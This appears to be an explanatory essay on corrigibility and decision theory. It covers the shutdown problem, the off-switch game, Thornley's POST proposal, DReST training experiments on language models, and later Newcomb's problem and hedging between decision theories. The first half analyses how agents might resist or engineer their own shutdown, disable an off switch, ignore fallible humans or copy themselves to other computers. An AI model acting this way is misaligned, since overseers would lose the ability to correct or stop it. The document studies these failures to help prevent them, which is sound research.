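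The other failure is that the agent may arrange its own shutdown after bad news. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so E[U_N | no press] is 10. The agent gets this amount as compensation after tails, which makes building the arm worth 10. An agent that can't reach the button might plan to do something destructive whenever it is unlucky, so that people press the button.

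Soares and colleagues note that this resembles the familiar objection that evidential decision theory encourages people to "manage the news". They suggest calculating the compensation from what *would* have happened if nobody had pressed the button. After tails the agent would have got nothing, so the arm would no longer be worth building. But this repair requires a theory of what would have happened, and decision theorists disagree about that too.

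The problem with the cranes seems harder to fix, because the fourth condition conflicts with the fifth. An agent that pursues its normal goal exactly as it would without a button has no reason to make other machines obey one. Telling it to preserve shutdown above all else could also fail, since it might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still stop. Armstrong's own version avoids this failure, but makes agents act as though they had false beliefs, so they may take bad gambles. Soares and colleagues concluded that the problem was unsolved, and that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation altogether.

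### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) keeps utility maximisation but changes what the agent knows. The robot wants whatever the human wants, but isn't sure what that is. If the human reaches for the off switch, that is evidence the robot was about to do something she wouldn't like.

The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the human decide. Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and switching off is worth 0. If she knows which it is and chooses correctly, the options are worth:

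- act at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- switch off: 0
- defer to her: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, for a robot, deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks its action could be either good or bad. This holds for the same reason that free information can't hurt a decision-maker who uses it well.

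Now suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

which is more than 2 only if *e* is below 0.4. More generally, if the robot gives the action a probability *p* of being good, and *p* is at least one half, it defers only if *e* is below 1 − *p*. In other words, it defers only if she is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is 99 percent sure will ignore a human who makes mistakes 2 percent of the time.

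Sometimes we don't want a person to be able to switch an agent off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. In their model, people make mistakes mainly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

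A robot can be both confident and wrong. The 2015 work on corrigibility had already raised this objection to designs that rely on uncertainty. Suppose programmers tell a system to maximise everyone's "internal satisfaction", and it is unsure only whether opiates or stimulants would do this better. It will study the question carefully, but it will still resist people who try to stop it from drugging them, because they object to the goal itself. So the robot must also be uncertain whether its designers made mistakes in telling it how to find out what people want.

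Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that has no idea what people want is useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss from excessive uncertainty grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

The original game also assumes that the human knows how good the action is. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) deals with cases where the human and the robot see different things. An invented example shows why this matters. A robot gardener can see whether a tree is diseased, but the owner can't. She knows whether children will be playing in the garden that afternoon, but the robot doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and spraying the tree has these values:

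| | No children | Children |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diseased tree | +10 | +1 |
| Healthy tree | +1 | −10 |

If the robot always defers, the owner will allow spraying when there are no children, which is worth 5.5 on average, and forbid it when there are, so this policy is worth 2.75. The robot does better if it sprays diseased trees without asking, which is worth 5.5 on average, and defers only about healthy ones, which is worth 0.5. That policy is worth 3. The owner and the robot are both rational and want the same thing, but under the best policy the robot sometimes acts without asking her. In this example, the robot could also get 3 by always deferring if it could tell her what it had seen.

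The argument also needs an uncertain agent, which training may not produce. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that agents will by default treat their goals as settled. It also acknowledges a rival view from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. He thinks corrigibility may be a "broad basin", meaning that training that rewards deference could produce a roughly corrigible agent that helps people correct its remaining faults. No result yet shows which view is right.

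The game has only one round, so it doesn't directly cover agents that rewrite themselves or build others. An uncertain robot would have a reason to build a successor that defers, but only to the extent that it expected the human's judgement to be useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in their model. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide for itself.

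### Why exact indifference is rare

In 2024, Elliott Thornley proved three theorems about why the shutdown problem is hard. According to the summary in *The Law of Stop* (2026), agents that meet some seemingly modest conditions will often try to prevent or cause their own shutdown, even when they must give something up to do so.

Thorstad restates Thornley's first theorem, which concerns an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone or make someone less or more likely to press it. Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available, that it prefers a higher chance of something better, and that it doesn't care about shifts of probability between equally good outcomes. He also assumes that it plans ahead by predicting its own later choices, and that it cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering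 itself. According to the theorem, such an agent will reliably try to prevent shutdown if it prefers what it expects when the button stays unpressed, and will try to get the button pressed if it prefers what it expects after a press.

An agent with no preference about when it is shut down would be safe, but this is hard to arrange if its preferences are complete. If it values running for a short time and running for a long time exactly equally, the slightest improvement to the long run makes the agent prefer it. The shutdown reward of 10 had the same problem.

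Thorstad rejects the assumption about tampering in cases where a human has asked the agent to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would like to eat something disgusting it has found on a walk but drops it when he tells it to. A request to stop could change an AI system's choice in two ways. It is evidence that carrying on may be disastrous, as in the off-switch game, and an agent that cares about people's wishes may prefer to obey even if it would otherwise prefer to carry on.

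So the theorem alone doesn't establish that resistance is likely, because the agent might care enough about people to obey. But Thornley wants a method that works even when training has failed to make the agent care. His theorems also assume completeness, so he can look for such a method by dropping that assumption.

### Preferences only between lives of the same length

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) proposes training agents to satisfy "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", or POST. A trajectory is roughly a possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths, however good or bad they are. Here, an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them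 at random.

This seems to imply that the agent would resist shutdown at random. Thornley answers that a competent agent in the real world can never choose an exact length. Whatever it does, it should assign a nonzero probability to shutdown at each possible time, since no evidence could raise a probability of zero. So it always chooses between gambles over the same set of lengths.

Thornley then assumes that an agent with no preference between several outcomes shouldn't give anything up to make some of them more likely. For example, if an ice cream seller spins a wheel to decide which flavour you get, and you have no preference between any of the flavours, you wouldn't bribe him to make one more likely. From this assumption and a version of POST for gambles, Thornley proves that the agent won't give anything up to make some lengths of life more likely than others. He calls this property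 Neutrality.

His example is an agent that cares only about paperclips. Resisting shutdown costs it one paperclip but makes a longer life more likely.

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short life | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) |
| Long life | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

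An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each length, finds that allowing shutdown is better for both lengths, and allows it. The proposal is attractive because the agent accepts shutdown even though its goal is useless to people.

This is a dominance argument, like the student's bad argument against studying, and Thorstad compares it to an excuse for not paying taxes. Thornley replies that such reasoning goes wrong only when the person prefers one outcome to the other. The student would rather study and pass than not study and fail, but the neutral agent has no preference between two paperclips in a long life and one in a short life. This defends the agent's consistency well, but the agent's owners may well care how long it keeps working.

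Thorstad's main objection is about this drawback. In one of his examples, an agent collects coins for two steps, or for five if it presses a button that delays shutdown. An agent trained to satisfy POST chooses each length half the time, even if the longer run would bring a million more coins. Thornley argues that neutral agents can still be useful when outcomes are uncertain, because they act as though they couldn't affect when shutdown happens. But if destruction counts as shutdown, it seems a neutral robot wouldn't take a minute to avoid an accident that would destroy it.

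The guarantee also requires that, for every way of resisting shutdown, there is a way of allowing it that is at least as good however long the agent lives, and better for some lengths of life. If resisting makes the agent no worse off at any length, Neutrality doesn't determine what it should do. A neutral agent that wanted paperclips would copy itself to someone else's computers if that would bring more paperclips however long it lived.

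### Training neutral agents

To produce this behaviour, researchers use a reward function called DReST. The agent goes through the same task many times. Its reward on run *i* is

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here *c* is its score, *m* is the best possible score for the length it chose, *k* is the number of available lengths, *n* is how many times it has already chosen that length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the short one on its first two runs. On the third, a perfect score earns 0.9 for the short length and about 1.11 for the long one. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't deliberately alternate between them. It does best by choosing a length at random and then getting the highest score it can for that length.

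Thornley, Roman and colleagues first tried this in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), using very simple agents that collected coins in small grids. The agents learned to choose lengths at random and to collect coins effectively for each length.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the experiments to neural networks in grids and to language models. On new grids, networks trained with DReST scored higher for the length they had chosen than networks trained with an ordinary reward, by 11 percent with one learning algorithm and 17 percent with another. The researchers had not expected this, and suggest that choosing lengths at random stopped the networks from relying too much on details of the training grids.

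The language models answered questions about when to shut down and how well to do a task. After training, they chose between earlier and later shutdown much more randomly, and still nearly always chose the better work. A harder test checked whether they would also refuse to accept lower scores for a better chance of a later shutdown, since they hadn't practised with uncertain outcomes. In one question, a model writing a legal summary has a 65 percent chance of an early shutdown, with a score of 3, and a 35 percent chance of a late one, with a score of 9. It can change these chances to 25 and 75 percent, but doing so lowers both scores by 2. The change raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral agent would refuse it.

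In October 2026, the team reported that the order of the options had partly caused its earlier results for language models. It repeated the experiments with larger models and put the options in random order. The table shows how often the models paid to influence shutdown, using the corrected figures from *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. In the last two columns, paying raised the expected score by at most 0.6.

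| Model | Ordinary reward | DReST | Ordinary reward, small gain | DReST, small gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

The training moved every model in the predicted direction, but a fully neutral agent would score zero. More random answers can't fully explain the fall, since randomness alone would move the figures towards 50 percent and two ended up below it. The models still influenced shutdown at least 94 percent of the time when doing so improved their scores for a given length. But they were answering questions about imaginary shutdowns, so it is unclear how they would behave if they could prevent a real one. The team also hasn't yet tested whether neutral agents are useful in the ordinary sense,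 where a longer life can count as an advantage.

### Rewriting itself and building other agents

An agent with incomplete preferences might rewrite itself to complete them in order to avoid money pumps. Thornley answers, much as he did in the dispute over coherence theorems, that the agent can avoid money pumps by sticking to a plan. This removes one reason for the agent to change itself, if training also teaches it to stick to its plans.

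Other agents are a bigger problem. In the discussion under *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a defender of the proposal conceded that POST doesn't guarantee anything about them. A neutral agent would build new agents if doing so looked good enough for every possible length of life. The defender pointed out that exact copies of a neutral agent would also be neutral, and that producing capable non-neutral agents would probably require a separate training process, which people might notice. A neutral agent also wouldn't give anything up to hide what it was doing merely to delay its own shutdown. These points are reassuring about copies, but less so about an agent that can easily get an ordinary AI system and put it to work.

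*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a different method, which changes a given goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts updates. According to the paper, the method meets all of the 2015 conditions except the one about new agents, which an extension covers. The paper also criticises Thornley's approach for treating even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty. Under that approach, an agent that will almost certainly be shut down tonight might still put effort into plans for next year.

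*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines these ideas by adding shutdown instructions to a game like Hadfield-Menell's, in which the robot tries to do what people want. Non-Archimedean utilities allow one kind of value to outweigh any amount of another. If obeying shutdown commands had this kind of priority, no setback to the project could justify building cranes that ignore them. But the designer would then have to prevent the agent from using all its resources to make sure that the cranes would stop.

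## How to judge a partial theory

Logical induction doesn't cover decisions, and the off-switch game covers only one choice by one robot. These limits aren't faults in themselves, because every partial theory leaves things out. To tell good partial theories from bad ones, it makes sense to start with the definitions, which anyone can check on paper, and to ask later how well agents do when they follow the theory.

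Wyeth has suggested three standards for theories of intelligence. The results shouldn't depend on arbitrary choices, the agent should be able to learn whatever the theory leaves open, and the theory should have a continuous version that a computer can improve in small steps. He thinks strength in one can partly make up for weakness in another. For example, an agent that learns quickly can recover from a poor choice in the definitions.

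### Arbitrary choices

Every mathematical model includes details that its author could have chosen differently, and Wyeth wants a theory's results not to depend on them. Turing's model of computation passes this test because changing such details doesn't affect which functions it can compute. Wyeth also wants a theory's results to be nearly right when its assumptions are nearly true. He thinks linear algebra is probably so useful because it has this property. Most things that people want to optimise vary smoothly, and a smooth curve looks straight if you zoom in far enough.

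A result from voting theory fails the test. When a group compares three options by majority vote, it may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Normative Formal Epistemology as Modelling* (Roussos 2021) describes simulations in which William Gehrlein assumed that every individual ranking is equally likely and found that these cycles become more common in larger groups. This made democracy look irrational, although real votes rarely produce cycles. Christian List later proved that suitable departures from equal likelihood, however slight, make the chance of a cycle approach zero as the group grows. Suppose each voter has a 51 percent chance of preferring A to B, B to C and A to C. Three voters may easily produce some other result, but the majority votes of a million people will almost certainly match all three preferences, so there is no cycle.

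Theories of rationality can be just as fragile. *Why the angels cannot choose* shows that one arguably natural set of constraints forces an ideal agent to be indifferent among whole families of goods, so it can't choose among them. The phrase "ideal rational agent" is therefore too vague to use until someone specifies the idealisation exactly. Wyeth has similar doubts about agent theory, because the best agent in Conway's Game of Life, a simple world of cells on a grid, probably looks nothing like the best agent on a Turing machine.

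### Learning what the theory leaves open

Bayesian probability doesn't specify a prior, but people with different priors often end up agreeing. Suppose a coin lands heads either 70 percent of the time or 30 percent of the time. Ann gives the higher figure a probability of 0.9, and Bob gives it 0.1. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the higher figure by 7/3, and each tail divides them by 7/3. After 17 heads and 7 tails, the odds are about 4,800 times higher. Ann is now 99.998 percent sure of the higher figure, and Bob is 99.8 percent sure.

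Wyeth's example of a likely failure is a search program that evolves robot controllers inside a physics simulator. The simulator never matches the real world exactly, so a controller that makes the robot walk well in simulation may not adapt to a real floor. Designers can build in more knowledge about the robot's surroundings, as they already do when they choose its sensors. Wyeth doesn't object to this if the agent can still learn the rest.

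A theory can pass this test for prediction but fail it for action. An AIXI agent with a dogmatic prior stays in its room because it expects hell outside, so it never sees the evidence that would change its beliefs. Wyeth suspects that such problems would disappear if the agent first learned from a long record of interactions. If the record included someone leaving the room unharmed, and the agent treated it as its own history, the expectation of hell would no longer keep it inside. This solution requires someone to know what to include in the record.

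### A continuous version

Wyeth admits that his third standard is more controversial. Training a neural network means adjusting a huge set of numbers to reduce its error. The gradient, which is the slope of the error with respect to each number, shows which way to adjust them all at once. A design made up of yes-or-no choices has no gradient. A thousand such choices allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ designs, and changing one choice may reveal little about the others.

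Wyeth observes that essentially all modern machine learning relies on gradients, and that most optimisation in industry seems to as well. He tentatively concludes that discrete optimisation over the real world is computationally intractable while continuous optimisation works, though he isn't sure why. So he is sceptical of theories that have no continuous version.

He thinks predicting by weighing all possible programs passes the test. Nobody can search all the programs, but he argues that training a transformer (the kind of network behind today's language models) to predict the next word is a continuous substitute for that search. Logical induction fails, as far as he can tell. He expects an agent to do better by learning to manipulate symbols in a mental workspace than by having logical reasoning built in. Demski sees a possible link between logical induction and existing methods, since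 a logical inductor's trust in its future beliefs resembles dynamic programming, a standard technique for working backwards from later values to earlier ones.

The evidence for this standard is mostly a record of what has worked so far, and there are exceptions. Navigation software, for example, finds the shortest route through a road network without using gradients. A theory can also clarify a problem even if nobody can implement it. The physicist Sadi Carnot described a perfect heat engine that no one can build. His theory gives the largest share of heat that any engine can turn into work:

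1 − T(cold) / T(hot)

A heat engine working between 300 and 600 degrees above absolute zero can be at most 50 percent efficient, so an engineer who has reached 45 percent knows there is little left to gain.

Wyeth partly accepts this. He doesn't mind if practical uses look distant during basic research, but thinks researchers should keep asking how their theories could become usable. He suggests that decision theory from five years ago should typically be ready for a machine learning conference today. Turing's 1936 model would not have met that standard, since the first stored-program computer didn't run until 1948.

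### Advice for imperfect agents

Eliezer Yudkowsky has compared ideal Bayesian reasoning to Carnot's engine. Demski finds the comparison useful, but he also wants principles that bounded agents can fully satisfy, and advice on how to become more rational. Such advice is hard to give. An agent can't simply reduce its distance from the ideal, because it would have to compute the ideal to measure the distance. Copying only part of the ideal may also leave the agent worse off.

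The axioms of probability fail his test. If an agent gives rain and no rain a probability of 0.6 each, the axioms imply that something is wrong, but not whether to change the pair to 0.6 and 0.4, to 0.4 and 0.6, or to 0.5 each. People often have a sense of which correction to make. In one of Demski's examples, someone values an event at 4.2, then splits it into two possibilities that they value at 1.1 and 3.4. They will usually trust the parts more and raise the total to 4.5. Demski would like a general theory of such corrections.

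Policy improvement, a method for Markov decision processes, passes the test. It starts with any policy, however bad, and calculates the value of each state under that policy. It then finds a state where a different action would do better and switches to that action. The new policy is at least as good as the old one from every state and better from at least one. If there are finitely many states and actions, repeating this eventually produces the best policy.

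Demski gives another example from game theory. When two drivers meet on a narrow road, both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right, so a driver can't choose a side using the concept of equilibrium alone. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra studied players who meet repeatedly and learn to make calibrated forecasts, so that events they predict with 70 percent confidence happen about 70 percent of the time. They showed that such players converge to a correlated equilibrium, in which nobody gains by departing from a shared pattern of play. Demski thinks learning rules of this kind are more fundamental than the equilibria they lead to.

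*The End of Decision Theory* rejects the demand that decision theory give advice. It holds that the theory describes how a certain idealised decider decides, and that this description is useful because it helps to explain real behaviour. Much of what ideal deciders do makes sense only because they differ from us, so, it argues, we shouldn't copy them. For example, someone with a perfect memory has no reason to write a shopping list, but most people who shopped without one would forget something.

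This is a good defence of a theory meant to explain, but it doesn't work for one that offers advice. A theory that recommends conduct has commitments about what agents are like, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* points out. But Demski's demand may also be too strong. Staras (2019) modelled conscious, rule-guided reasoning and found that it can satisfy some but not all requirements of rational choice theory. If so, advice that works through such reasoning couldn't make an agent fully rational by that theory's standards.

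### Stability and the unlimited case

Testing a partial theory's reflective stability is fairest within the theory's own domain. A causal decision theory agent that expects a predictor to examine it will rewrite itself, which is a failure if the theory is supposed to cover predictors. If others respond only to what the agent does, it has no such reason to rewrite itself. Updateless decision theory passes in the fair worlds of the tiling theorems. But an agent that will always follow an arbitrary rule, such as obeying lizards, is stable too, so passing this test is only weak evidence for a theory.

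A theory of bounded agents should also reduce to the ideal theory when the bounds are removed. Logical induction meets this test because its prices converge to consistent probabilities. Gigerenzer's take-the-best rule can suit an agent that has seen only a few examples, but it fails the test because it ignores later cues even when they outweigh the first, no matter how much time and data it has.

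Demski thinks a mismatch may sometimes come from a flaw in the ideal. If bounded agents have no plausible way to reach some equilibrium, he sees less reason to call it rational. He also notes that the theory of logical induction turned out to be much richer than the ideal prior it grew out of.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Performance looks like the most direct test, since we can see which agents end up best off. One-boxers have long asked two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Suppose 1,000 people take one box in Newcomb's problem, 1,000 take both, and the predictor correctly predicts the choices of 99 percent of each group.

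| | Opaque box was full | Opaque box was empty | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Took one box | 990 people got $1,000,000 | 10 people got nothing | $990,000 |
| Took both boxes | 10 people got $1,001,000 | 990 people got $1,000 | $11,000 |

One-boxers are much richer on average. But if you compare only people whose box was full, or only people whose box was empty, the two-boxers have $1,000 more. Defenders of CDT say this is the right comparison, because nobody's choice affected what was in the box. On their view, one-boxers are rich because the predictor gave them a better opportunity. Heirs are also richer than most people, but this doesn't show that they make better decisions.

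That reply is harder to give when the prediction can't fail. *Can you control the past?* argues from the case of deterministic twins, among others, that CDT is wrong, but leaves open which theory is right. Such twins always make the same choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so a defender of CDT can't compare cooperators with defectors whose twins cooperated, because there are none. The defender has to appeal to what *would* have happened if one twin had acted differently, and the disagreement is about whether that matters.

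A performance test also needs a problem on which the theories give different answers. David Lewis objected that EDT recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news". In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2023) agree with him, but think Newcomb's problem doesn't show this, since functional decision theory and some other theories give the same answer as EDT in that problem. *Egan and Agents* notes that the medical cases allow a more confident verdict, and that people usually take them to favour CDT.

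### Fair problems

Every theory does badly on some problem. Suppose a being gives $1,000,000 to anyone who reasons by EDT, whatever they choose, and nothing to anyone else. EDT agents would get rich, but that wouldn't be evidence for EDT. The usual way to exclude such cases is to count a problem as fair only if results depend on what an agent does, not on how it decides. But "what an agent does" could mean its act in the situation it faces, or its whole policy, including what it would do in situations that never arise.

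| Problem | Fair if only the act may matter | Fair if the whole policy may matter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor | Yes | Yes |
| Counterfactual mugging | No: after heads, Omega pays you for what you would have done after tails | Yes |
| Newcomb's problem with a predictor who reads church lists | No | No: people with the same policy may have different backgrounds |
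| A prize for reasoning by EDT | No | No |

A defender of CDT can reject both definitions and say that a problem is fair only if the results depend on what the agent causes by acting. Newcomb's problem then isn't fair, because the contents of the box depend on a prediction that the agent can no longer influence. Each definition favours the theory that evaluates whatever the definition says the results should depend on. To decide whether a problem is fair, we first have to decide whether an agent's predictable disposition is part of what she does or part of her circumstances, and that question is close to the one CDT and its rivals disagree about.

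So performance can't show which theory is right in general, but it can guide a designer who knows what situations an agent will face. If other programs will read the agent's code, for example, she can compare policies by their results without deciding whether those programs treat the agent fairly.

### Models with a domain

Many philosophers now treat formal theories of rationality the way scientists treat models. Titelbaum (2021) says in *Normative Modeling* that every model has a framework, an interpretation and a domain of applicability. In a Bayesian model, for example, the framework is the mathematics of probability, the interpretation links probabilities to degrees of belief, and the domain is the set of cases the model covers. Colyvan (2013) argues in *Idealisations in normative models* that many supposed norms of rationality are only idealisations adopted for convenience, like the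 assumption that fluids can't be compressed.

Roussos poses a dilemma for treating Bayesianism as a theory of rationality rather than a model. A Bayesian agent is certain of every logical truth. If rationality requires this certainty, mathematicians were irrational to have any doubts about Fermat's Last Theorem before someone proved it. If it doesn't, a theory that includes the requirement makes a false claim about rationality. But the requirement may be a harmless simplification in a model of how people should reason about the weather.

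Such a model needs a "key", like the key to a map, that explains which features to take seriously. Suppose someone thinks A is more likely than B and B more likely than C, but has never compared A with C. Taken literally, a standard Bayesian model treats the missing comparison as a failure. With a suitable key, it requires only that she could fill the gap consistently, by judging A more likely than C. Roussos (2022) suggests in *Modelling in Normative Ethics* that much of ethics also works with models.

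On this view, a counterexample counts directly against a theory only if it falls within the theory's domain. The case of the man who keeps buying boxes from a seller who predicts his choices would not refute a version of CDT that excludes predictors. It would still be a reason to prefer a rival theory that did equally well in cases without predictors and could also handle this one.

This defence may seem to excuse any failure. The philosopher Rosanna Keefe rejects it for her theory of vague language and asks readers to take every implication of the theory literally, so that a counterexample can refute it. Roussos answers that modellers should state their domain in advance and check whether their results still hold when the idealisations change. Gehrlein's results failed this check. The domain also has to include real agents. If Bayesians limited their theory to people who have an exact probability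 for every proposition, they would avoid most objections but could advise almost nobody.

*Pluralism about rationality in economics*, by DesRoches and Wells, applies a similar idea. They think we should judge a concept of rationality by how well it answers the questions it was built for, just as we don't fault a paintbrush for being bad at hammering nails. One of their examples is the economist Gary Becker, who was interested in how markets respond to change and held that a market can be rational even if its customers aren't. Suppose each shopper has $12 and spends a random part of it on apples. When apples are $1 each, shoppers buy six on average, and when they are $2 each, shoppers buy three. A model in which shoppers maximise utility can correctly predict this fall in demand, even though none of them does so. Psychologists who want to know how people choose need a different model.

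Treating theories as models doesn't settle whether there is a unified theory. Roussos is neutral on whether the work will end in one true theory or a collection of models, but he doubts that any single model could supply universal laws.

### Three theories compared

The table applies these tests to three partial theories. Some of the ratings are a matter of judgement.

| Test | Markov decision processes | Logical induction | Off-switch game |
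| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Domain | The current state is visible and includes everything relevant to what happens next | Beliefs about provable claims, but no decisions | One choice, with a human who can judge the robot's action |
| Survives arbitrary choices | Mostly: often works when the assumptions are slightly wrong | Yes in the long run; early beliefs can be almost anything | Partly: a small rate of human error matters if the robot is confident |
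| Gaps can be learned | Yes, if no mistake is permanent | Yes, but perhaps very slowly | Partly: the designer has to supply the robot's initial beliefs |
| Continuous version | Yes | None known | Not established |
| Advice for improving | Yes: policy improvement | Yes, for beliefs | Only about when to defer |
| Reflectively stable | Doesn't apply: the agent can't change itself | Yes, for trust in future beliefs | Doubtful: a robot with other sources of information may disable the switch |
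| Leads back to the ideal | Yes | Yes | Yes: without human error, deferring is never worse |
| Performance | Strong in video games and similar tasks | Traders can't exploit it without limit, but it is too slow to use | Good in the model if the human is reliable enough |

Adding up these scores would be a mistake. Logical induction's lack of a continuous version is a serious problem for someone who wants to build an AI system with it, but hardly matters to someone who wants to know whether an agent can consistently trust its future beliefs. Markov decision processes score best overall, partly because they leave out predictors, successors and hidden facts. The off-switch game shows that a robot can have a reason to accept correction, but not how to build a robot that always will.

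### When partial theories disagree

Scientists often use models that contradict each other. Roussos mentions that they model water as a continuous fluid to explain waves, and as particles to explain how ink spreads. *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) describes a slime mould that finds the shortest path through a maze. Control theorists model it as a set of feedback loops, and developmental biologists as cells pursuing goals. Each model predicts some of the mould's behaviour well. But someone facing Newcomb's problem has to take either one box or both, so they can't follow two theories with conflicting answers.

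William MacAskill's proposal is to weigh the theories by how likely you think each is to be correct. For each act you multiply the expected value that each theory assigns to it by your credence in that theory, and add up the results:

Overall value of *a* = Σ (credence in T) × (expected value of *a* under T)

At 99 percent accuracy, taking one box is better by $979,000 under EDT, and taking both is better by $1,000 under CDT. If *c* is your credence in EDT and the rest goes to CDT, you should take one box when

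c × 979,000 > (1 − c) × 1,000

which means that *c* is above 1,000/980,000, or about 0.1 percent. So someone who is 99 percent sure of CDT should still take one box. If the large prize is only $1,100, EDT values one box at $1,089 and both at $1,011. The difference is now only $78, so *c* has to be above 1,000/1,078, or about 93 percent.

*The Evidentialist's Wager*, by MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, supports this kind of hedging with two further cases. In the first, the transparent box holds $980,000 and the opaque box may hold $1,000,000. If the predictor is 99 percent accurate, taking both boxes and taking only the opaque one are each worth $990,000 under EDT, while taking both is $980,000 better under CDT. Even someone who strongly favours EDT therefore loses nothing by taking both. In the second case, the transparent box is empty, so CDT is indifferent and EDT favours taking only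 the opaque box. It seems reasonable to take both boxes in the first case and only the opaque box in the second, but neither theory alone requires this pair of choices.

They also imagine a book from the year 10,000 that proves which decision theory is correct and costs $5. If lives depended on your choice, it would seem reckless not to buy it. But under either theory, paying $5 and then doing what that theory recommends is worse than doing it immediately. The book is worth buying only if you should take your uncertainty about the theories into account.

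There is some evidence that people hedge. MacAskill and colleagues report a study, run with some co-authors, in which people were more likely to take one box when more was at stake for EDT. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* considers whether hedging explains the views of LessWrong readers. In a 2012 survey, 61.4 percent of them took one box and 6.6 percent took both. In a separate poll, most were at least 99 percent confident in one-boxing. This doesn't rule out hedging, because someone unsure which theory is right could still be confident about taking one box.

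Altruists who hedge between EDT and CDT may have reason to act as EDT recommends even if they think CDT is much more likely to be correct. Suppose the transparent box contains one dose of a life-saving cure, and the opaque box contains ten if a 99 percent accurate predictor expected you to take only that box. Taking only the opaque box saves 8.8 more lives in expectation under EDT, while taking both saves one more under CDT, so a credence of about 10 percent in EDT is enough to favour taking one box. If 99 other people face the same problem and will certainly choose as you do, the difference under EDT rises to 880 lives. Under CDT it is still one, because you don't cause their choices, so a credence of about 0.1 percent is enough. MacAskill and colleagues think that a very large universe probably contains many people whose choices match yours in this way, and that altruists should therefore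 typically act as EDT recommends.

MacAskill (2016) had earlier used the same approach to argue for CDT in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*. The two conclusions are compatible because one is about which theory to prefer and the other is about how to act while you are unsure.

### Can the theories' values be compared?

The calculation assumes that a dollar under EDT counts the same as a dollar under CDT. You could instead rescale the theories so that the gap between the better and worse act is the same size under each. With two theories and two acts, you would then follow the theory you found more likely, however much was at stake.

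MacAskill and colleagues think a common scale is justified here, because EDT and CDT use different probabilities but take the agent's values as given. They consider the objection that this choice favours EDT. The same worry arises in comparing theories that value total welfare with those that value average welfare. If the two agree about a world with one person, the stakes are higher on the total view in every larger world.

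They answer that a common scale can also reduce the stakes for EDT. In their example, an evil twin faces the same choice as you with half as much money, makes the same decision, and gives his winnings to a charity that undoes the work of yours. This halves the difference between the acts under EDT, from $9,600 to $4,800, and leaves it at $10,000 under CDT. The reply is convincing for these two theories, but it doesn't help with partial theories that give no values. Take-the-best picks the larger city without giving a measure of how much better that answer is, so there is nothing to multiply by a credence.

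### Justifying the weighing rule

The rule for weighing theories is itself a decision theory, and people can reasonably doubt it. Under one rival, My Favourite Theory, you follow whichever theory you find most credible and ignore the stakes. The weighing rule also has causal and evidential versions. If you should account for your uncertainty about CDT and EDT, it seems you should also account for your uncertainty about these rules, which requires another rule, and so on without end.

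Sometimes this does no harm. Suppose someone gives EDT a credence of 10 percent and CDT 90 percent. In the original Newcomb's problem, she takes one box if she weighs the theories and both if she follows My Favourite Theory. Now suppose she is unsure which of these two rules to use. If she is 60 percent confident in weighing, she takes one box whether she weighs the rules or follows the one she prefers. If she is only 40 percent confident in weighing, she still takes one box if she weighs the rules, because so much more money is at stake, but she takes both if she follows the rule she prefers.

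MacAskill and colleagues call the regress a major challenge and assume for the sake of argument that it has a solution. They also aren't sure what kind of "ought" the weighing rule involves. Someone unsure about ethics can distinguish what is morally right from what it is rational to do given the uncertainty. But CDT and EDT are already theories of what is rational, so someone unsure which is right can't draw the same distinction.

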